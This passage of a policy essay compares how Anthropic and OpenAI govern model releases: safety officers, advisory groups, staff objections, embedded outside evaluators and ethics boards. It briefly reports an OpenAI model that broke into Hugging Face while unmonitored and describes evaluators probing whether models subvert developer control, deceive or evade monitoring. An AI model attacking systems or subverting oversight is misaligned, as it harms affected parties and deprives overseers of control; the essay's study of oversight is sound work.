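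**Competence.** Both companies probably do best on this condition. The RSO receives a report by specialists, along with their colleagues' objections. The SAG can order deep dives and ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Neither document sets qualifications for the job, but a chair or officer who doesn't know biology, for instance, can get help.

Expert help is less useful when the company misjudges a model before anyone examines it. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Preparedness Framework has a similar weakness, because it covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, a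 dangerous model may not reach the SAG until someone proposes to deploy it.

In the bank guidance, influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and support from senior management. The RSO has explicit authority to approve a release. The post also seems to be senior, because Anthropic requires that staff can send complaints to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives may. The SAG chair has no explicit authority over a release and depends on standing and support.

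The SAG still has some influence. It puts its reasoning on record, employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, and the board's committee can demand reports from leadership, so a chief executive who overrode the SAG could expect questions. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, but leadership may have been listening to the SAG or may have been cautious enough to wait anyway. A case in which the two disagreed would be a better test of the SAG's influence.

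On paper, Anthropic's RSO has the influence that OpenAI's SAG chair lacks, but the incentives of both are doubtful. Anthropic could improve this with a small change, by having the board appoint and dismiss the RSO. OpenAI would have to change more, because a SAG chair appointed by the board could still only give advice.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The SAG relies on other staff to run tests and write reports. In August 2026 a dispute broke out over what had happened to the preparedness team, which was central to that work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), which summarises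 the newspaper's account, describes the move as part of a wider restructuring. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks.

OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged in its updated article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

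In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate subjects, and Constantin notes that this is not in dispute. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself. His staying fits a reorganisation better than a purge, but his new role also means the team lost its leader.

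Neither account describes OpenAI abolishing the SAG, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't give the preparedness team a vote on releases, so the formal decision process stayed the same. The quality of the evidence going into it may have changed. Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view. This would matter for a model whose danger comes from a combination of abilities, such as finding security flaws and working for days without supervision. A cyber specialist might judge the first ability manageable and an autonomy specialist the second, with nobody responsible for considering them together. On OpenAI's account, Jain would have that responsibility, and the SAG should also see all the reports.

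The timing makes the change harder to judge. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chloe Bakalar (head of ethics), Joshua Achiam (chief futurist) and Johannes Heidecke (safety leader) had all recently left. Adnkronos adds that OpenAI had already dissolved three other groups in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Each change may have had a sensible explanation, but together they meant that many of the people who were used to questioning releases, and who knew how earlier decisions had gone, were no longer in the same jobs when Astra came up for review.

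Reorganisations can also leave the written rules out of date. The Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the reported change, lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose updates. It is unclear who holds that post now. When a company removes or merges a post that has safety duties, it should have to say who takes over each duty.

### Staff who object

A safety lead can refuse a release only over problems they know about, and often the person who knows is an engineer several levels below. Staff also need a way to object when the safety lead is wrong.

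Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

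Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the unredacted report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The drawback is that fewer people can notice if something important is missing.

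These channels are for breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a release is permitted but unwise has to rely on the round of internal criticism before a Risk Report, which the chief executive, the RSO and eventually the board see. If the model comes out between reports, the employee has no comparable route under the policy.

OpenAI's channel is wider in one respect, because the Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations or about how the company implements the framework. Employees do this through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to investigating reports of noncompliance and correcting any violations it confirms. The framework itself does not mention retaliation, letting employees choose who receives their report, or regular reports to the board.

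In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers denied this and alleged that OpenAI had punished them on a pretext for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He also wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

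The three fired researchers published an open letter on October 8 to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. OpenAI replied that there had been a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

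Outsiders can't tell who is right because the evidence is confidential. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. He also expects staff to speak less freely, whoever is right. That seems likely. Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Colleagues who remember that post may now conclude that criticism can get them fired, even if he was really dismissed over a leak.

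There is no public evidence that any of the three had tried to stop a particular release, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI punishes people for refusing one. But it does show how hard it is to tell whether a company has kept a promise not to retaliate, because a company will rarely say it dismissed someone for objecting, and it sometimes has a genuine reason to dismiss a person who has objected. A board member with access to the evidence could review any dismissal of a person who has recently filed a safety objection. That would be slow and awkward, but the remaining staff wouldn't have to rely on the company's spokesperson for an explanation.

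### One accountable executive or a binding refusal?

A serious argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that when one person makes the decision, everyone knows whom to blame if it goes wrong. With two or three approvers, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. A chief executive can also weigh things a safety lead is not responsible for, such as the patients or programmers who would benefit from a better model, or the security flaws the new version would fix.

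A safety lead with a veto has lopsided incentives too. People will hear about it if a model they approved causes a disaster, but few will ever know if they block a model that would have been harmless. They may therefore refuse too often, and delay isn't always the safe choice. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace. This argument is convenient for any company that wants to launch, which is a reason to doubt how often it applies. But deciding whether it applies requires a judgement about the whole industry, and a safety lead reading test reports may not be the best person to make it.

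One argument for giving the safety lead a binding refusal is that the chief executive faces daily pressure from investors, customers and rivals to release the model. The chief executive can easily override an adverse recommendation if only a few insiders know about it. If the safety lead can refuse, the chief executive has to change the plan or persuade somebody who has read the evidence. Wrongly approving a release is also often worse than wrongly refusing one. A mistaken refusal may lose the company several weeks of sales, but nobody can recall model weights after their release.

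Giving the safety lead a veto also gives the chief executive more reason to fill the post with someone agreeable. If the chief executive can choose and dismiss the safety lead, a veto may be worth less than blunt advice from someone secure in their job. A safety lead with a veto therefore needs to be appointed by the board for a fixed term of several years and protected from dismissal without the board's consent.

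A company can hold one executive accountable for approvals and still give the safety lead real power to refuse them. The chief executive would sign every release and answer for it. The safety lead could refuse in writing, and the refusal would stand unless the board overruled it in writing within a set time. The safety lead could refuse only changes that give a model more users or more freedom, and so could not block a rollback or a new restriction.

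Suppose the company wants to let its model send emails and run code on customers' computers, starting on Monday. The Thursday before, an engineer reports that nobody has tested the monitoring system on emails, and the safety lead refuses the release. The chief executive can postpone it, launch with the email function switched off, or ask the board to overrule the refusal within five days. If the chief executive goes to the board, it receives the engineer's report and both executives' arguments. The refusal would probably delay one feature by a week.

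This arrangement would help only when someone inside the company has seen the danger and the person in charge of the launch disagrees, so it probably would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Board members would also have less than a week to settle a technical argument between two people who know the model better than they do.

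## Why include an independent auditor, and what can one stop?

An independent auditor can give the board an outside opinion when it has to settle a disagreement between the chief executive and the safety lead, and can tell the public whether the company's evidence is sound. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises. The assessors can criticise the companies in public, within limits, but neither company has announced that any of them can stop a release.

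### Why a developer's own assurance is weak evidence

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and it earns money once the model is on sale. Its staff choose the tests, run them and write the report. Even if they are entirely honest, an outsider learns little from the report, because a company that has overlooked a fault, or persuaded itself not to worry about one, will report that its model is safe, just as a company with a safe model will.

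An outsider learns little from a company's own approval of a model if its reviewers pass most flawed models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 candidate models have a serious hidden flaw, and the company's reviewers pass all 90 sound models and 8 of the 10 flawed ones. A model that passes then has an 8 in 98 chance of being flawed, or about 8%, compared with 10% before the review. If an independent auditor passes all the sound models but only 2 of the flawed ones, the chance after a pass falls to 2 in 92, or about 2%. The auditor's pass is more informative only because the auditor rejects more of the flawed models. An auditor who passes every model leaves the chance at 10%, however independent they look on paper.

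Developers have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the company, and the company could not pay for all of it. A developer keeps the revenue from its releases but would bear only part of the losses from such a disaster.

Publishing more information would help outsiders only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that outside experts get deep, secure access to this material, check the developer's claims against it, and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for inviting evaluators in, explaining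 that some of the information behind its safety decisions would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

### Internal audit, procedural audit and technical assessment

"Audit" can mean several quite different jobs, and a company that has arranged for one may still lack the others.

An internal audit team, the third line in the Three Lines Model, reports to the board instead of to senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that such a team could find safety practices that exist on paper but don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. At the imaginary company, an internal auditor might discover that the safety lead's office had reviewed every release in under an hour, which no test of the model would reveal.

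Internal auditors have an advantage over external ones because they are there all year and already have clearance to see most things, but they also depend on the company for their salaries. Schuett lists three limits of an internal audit team: it slows work down, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices. The last limit seems especially serious in AI, where the people best able to spot a flawed evaluation usually design evaluations for a living. Schuett also cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are encouraging but not conclusive, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

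A procedural audit, such as Anthropic's roughly annual outside review, checks whether a company did what it promised. The reviewer of our imaginary company would ask whether the safety lead saw the test report before signing, and whether staff recorded the objections. The reviewer could answer both questions without knowing any biology, which makes this kind of audit comparatively cheap and hard to dispute. But a company with poor procedures can follow them perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

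In an outside technical assessment, experts examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's tests. METR does this kind of work, though according to Schuett it sees itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. A technical assessor might find that the weapons filter fails when users write in Swahili, but could easily miss that the chief executive had overruled the safety lead unless somebody mentioned it.

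### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, and a central fund, rather than the plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff also repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon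 after the audit, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to how much plants normally differ, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

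So auditors measuring the same chimneys reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. A few bad auditors are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers assigned plants to the two sets of rules at random. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the plants under the new rules got all the changes at once.

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer picks and pays its assessor. But a Gujarati auditor who reported a false reading could usually have measured the true one, whereas an AI assessor may work honestly and still miss a dangerous ability, which better incentives won't fix. Gujarat's regulator also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and the power to punish plants that exceeded it, which probably explains why truthful reports led to cleaner air. An assessor's report on an AI model usually goes to the company and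 the public, and neither has to act on it.

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and someone else could hire the assessors. Back-checks would suit the parts of an assessment that a second team can repeat, such as the filter test with its 100 attempts. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI model, whereas Gujarat had many qualified auditors. Developers also worry about people who have seen one company's secrets going to work at the next.

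### Who pays the AI assessors

The criteria Anthropic published in October rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the requirement of financial independence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies.

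The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as a partner for evaluating models inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in the technology's good reputation. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic candidly called pooled or government funding a better system in the same announcement. No such fund exists, so having the company pay its own evaluator may be the only way to start, but the same arrangement failed in Gujarat.

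Social ties matter as well as financial ones. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. But most people who know enough to assess these models have trained, worked or shared houses with the people who build them, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave assessors who are independent but easy to fool. Brundage and colleagues suggest more practical rules: disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

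### Four levels of assurance

An audit's conclusion also depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. If a developer gives the auditor a summary of its test results, the auditor can check the arithmetic but not whether the summary leaves out a bad run. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report can see how much the auditor took on trust.

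AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues were writing. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for every developer of frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most advanced. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

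At AAL-3, and still more at AAL-4, an auditor assumes less and examines the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do this, and Brundage and colleagues treat both levels as research goals. At our imaginary company, an AAL-4 auditor would need a way to establish that there was no second, secret version of the model on other computers, which is much harder than testing the version the company shows them.

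The levels are useful because they stop a company from presenting a two-week look at one model as proof that the company is safe. They do not measure the quality of the work, and a careless auditor with complete access could produce a worse report than a careful one with very little. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would get more work if developers followed the paper's advice.

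An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

### What the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can do

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. When the companies then negotiated terms with the evaluators, they argued mostly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control because they were concerned about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this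 did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes as fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

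These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

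OpenAI's terms differ for each assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

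METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer), will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. thezvi makes the same comparison and passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

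OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Publication | Redaction | Power to stop a release |
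|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | None from Anthropic | No approval needed | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | None announced |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, data and records; approved staff | Unclear | Two reports, with limits on using what staff tell them | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | None announced |
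| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | None from OpenAI | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | Non-public information; Transluce can report the effect | None announced; full findings go to a board committee |
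| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Some findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information | None announced |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | One person each, under escort; code, documents and some staff | None to METR; unclear for Redwood | Broad summary only | Sensitive information; assessors could not disclose redactions | None announced |

Because the assessors can't stop releases, their influence comes mainly from publicity, so limits on what they can publish matter a great deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about these limits. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it may not publish results about such models. If it found something alarming in a model due for release the following week, it could not warn the public until the model was out. It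 could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete findings, and the board can reverse a release decision. Transluce's best chance of stopping a release would therefore be to persuade that committee in private.

Apollo's terms present a different obstacle by restricting what it can publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, and the right to disclose a refusal gives Apollo some leverage. But without confirmation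 or independent evidence, readers would not learn what the engineer said.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, a principle reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is good practice for security holes, because publishing early would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding such as "the company tested the wrong checkpoint", which wouldn't help attackers and which the public would want to know before the release.

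### Criticism of access and scale

Many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme much weaker than what Altman promised. Transluce agrees about its own part, describing its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

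This last restriction may do more damage than the missing documents. An employee worried about a coming release is unlikely to tell an outsider who must first inform the employer, especially a few weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information. Assessors often don't know which documents to ask for until somebody tells them where to look.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but most of the facts the article relies on are in the announcements. For instance, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported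 on December 4 that Nightingale researchers think the access limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. That would be awkward for everyone, because OpenAI could then point to an assessment that had found nothing.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told the radio station that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens as described, it would come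 much closer to auditing an approval than anything in the first phase.

The small size of the audit team is a problem at Anthropic too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Three outside researchers had a similar problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

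Six people could not check every claim in a Risk Report, but they could still do useful work on one release by picking ten claims at random and tracing each back to the raw data. The Gujarat researchers similarly repeated only some of the measurements. A company that doesn't know which claims the assessors will check has a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Reviews that arrive after the decision

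Even a thorough review can't affect a release if it comes too late. Anthropic's board receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Where the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for external review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over the reviewers.

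The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the outside reviewers' comments before releasing a model. If the two executives approve a report on June 1 and the board receives it on June 3, the reviewers have it by June 10 and their comments are due by July 10. Anthropic could release a model covered by the report on June 2, and the comments could then arrive more than five weeks after the public got the model. Outsiders' comments on the earlier draft might well change a decision, but that process is less formal than the review.

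A review from earlier in the year took longer. In a review dated May 8, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

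A late review can still correct the record, and it may improve the next report, because its writers know that someone competent will read it closely. But it can't hold a model back. The annual procedural review is even more limited in this respect, since a reviewer in December may be looking at a release from January, and Anthropic may have replaced that model by then.

The METR team at Anthropic might change this even if the policy stays the same. People who work in the office and see the same systems as the risk teams can learn of a problem before the executives approve a release. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. A warning in the week before a launch would probably influence the decision somewhat, because METR could publish it later. But its effect would depend on the goodwill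 of the people receiving it, unless Anthropic delayed the release until the warning was answered.

### Bank examiners, and a supervisor who could say no

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so the public needs someone inside who can spot reckless behaviour in time. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

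The biggest difference is that a bank examiner's authority comes from the public agency they work for, while METR's comes from Anthropic's invitation. A bank can't choose its examiner, negotiate what the examiner may read or end the arrangement, and the agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. SE Gyges objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms improved METR's right to publish but didn't answer that objection. Withdrawing the invitation would embarrass Anthropic, which is some protection, but that protection would be weakest in a crisis, when the company might accept the embarrassment to avoid a report.

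Rosenbacke and co-authors have proposed a supervisor with the power to stop releases, which the embedded assessors lack. It could block a bad release even if the chief executive, the safety lead and the board all approved it. However, there are serious objections to the proposal.

One problem is liability. If a supervisor approves a model and it helps someone attack a hospital, the developer will point to the approval in court. Developers might also put less effort into their own checks if they expected someone else to find the faults. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability, and a law could apply the same principle to a supervisor by keeping the developer fully liable for any model it was allowed to release. The supervisor's own liability is harder to settle. If it had to pay for every harmful model it approved, it would have an incentive to refuse too often,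 as a safety lead with a veto does. Limiting its liability to negligence or bad faith seems more sensible.

Competence is probably the harder problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that assessments become less accurate as systems become more complex. A supervisor would face the same uncertainty as the company, with less knowledge of the model and lower salaries to offer. Its staff could refuse or approve a release because they had misunderstood a test.

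But a supervisor can recognize bad evidence for a release without being able to predict how the model will behave. Auditors in other fields have this narrower skill. The supervisor could leave the developer to judge how much risk is acceptable, and stop a release only when the evidence did not support the developer's claims. Some dangerous models would still be released because sound tests had missed the danger, but the supervisor would be blocking releases only on grounds it was competent to judge.

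Someone also has to check the supervisor, which might become too friendly with the companies or too quick to refuse releases. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" for private AI auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. It would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A similar body could examine a sample of a public supervisor's approvals and refusals each year. The Gujarat back-checks suggest that this body would not need a long chain of further checkers above it. Rechecking a random sample was part of a package that made auditors far more truthful, and nobody had to audit every reading the back-checkers took. For a developer with an urgent complaint, a quick appeal to a court would matter more than an annual review.

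The imaginary company plans to release its candidate on Monday and reports that its filter blocked 97 of 100 attempts. On the Thursday before, the supervisor's examiner finds that the testers ran those attempts on an earlier checkpoint, before the last round of training. The examiner uses this limited power to hold the release until the company repeats the test on the version it intends to ship, which takes two days. If the filter now blocks 96, it still meets the company's limit of 95, and the release can go ahead on time. If it blocks 88, the company has failed its own condition, so the examiner doesn't have to decide whether 95 was the right number.

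## What does an ethics board or safety committee add?

An ethics board exists to judge what the company ought to do, such as whether blocking 95 weapons requests out of 100 is too low a standard, or whether anybody should sell a chatbot companion to lonely teenagers. The supervisor's examiner in the last example could hold a release because the company had tested the wrong checkpoint, but had no authority to object on either of these grounds.

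These bodies vary widely in their power over the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release even when the model has passed its tests. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision after two executives have made it. The advisory boards that Google, Axon and OpenAI set up could give advice, object or resign, but the companies could proceed anyway.

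### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five things a company has to decide when setting up an ethics board: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it gets.

A board might advise the directors on research priorities, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or take complaints from whistleblowers without having any role in releases. To influence a particular version, it needs to oversee releases. Some boards that do so might only write a general strategy, for instance that customers should use powerful models through a hosted service and not download them. Such a board would not learn that three of the imaginary company's 100 test attacks got through. Other boards might examine each model, much as a university's review board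 examines each experiment on people.

A board's legal form affects what it knows and whether the company must obey it. An internal board of employees hears more, because its members know their colleagues and how the company works. But senior management can disband it, and the company has no legal duty to follow its decisions. An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. Even then, it can't physically stop a launch, and a company that ignores it faces at most liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over AI models.

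They argue that a company should not be able to remove board members for their decisions, and that the board should choose its own future members. Otherwise the company could change the board's direction over time without overruling it. Members also need time. None of the external boards in the paper seemed to require full-time work, and the lightest commitment it considers is an hour or two a week. Someone with two hours a week can't check the safety case for a new model and has to trust whoever summarised it.

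Voting rules can decide whether a version is released. Suppose the imaginary company's ethics board has ten members, seven attend, and five vote against the release. If the board can refuse by a majority of those present, it needs four votes, so the release stops. If it needs a majority of all its members, it needs six, so the release goes ahead although only two people supported it. If the release instead needed the board's approval, two votes in favour would not be enough under either count. A board that can only refuse a release allows it by failing to act, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction.

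A board's meeting schedule also affects whether it can review a model before release. Google's council planned to meet four times a year, and Axon's board had two official meetings. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting but can call a remote one at two days' notice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and its conversational variant six days apart, so a board that met only quarterly would probably have met after both were already in public use.

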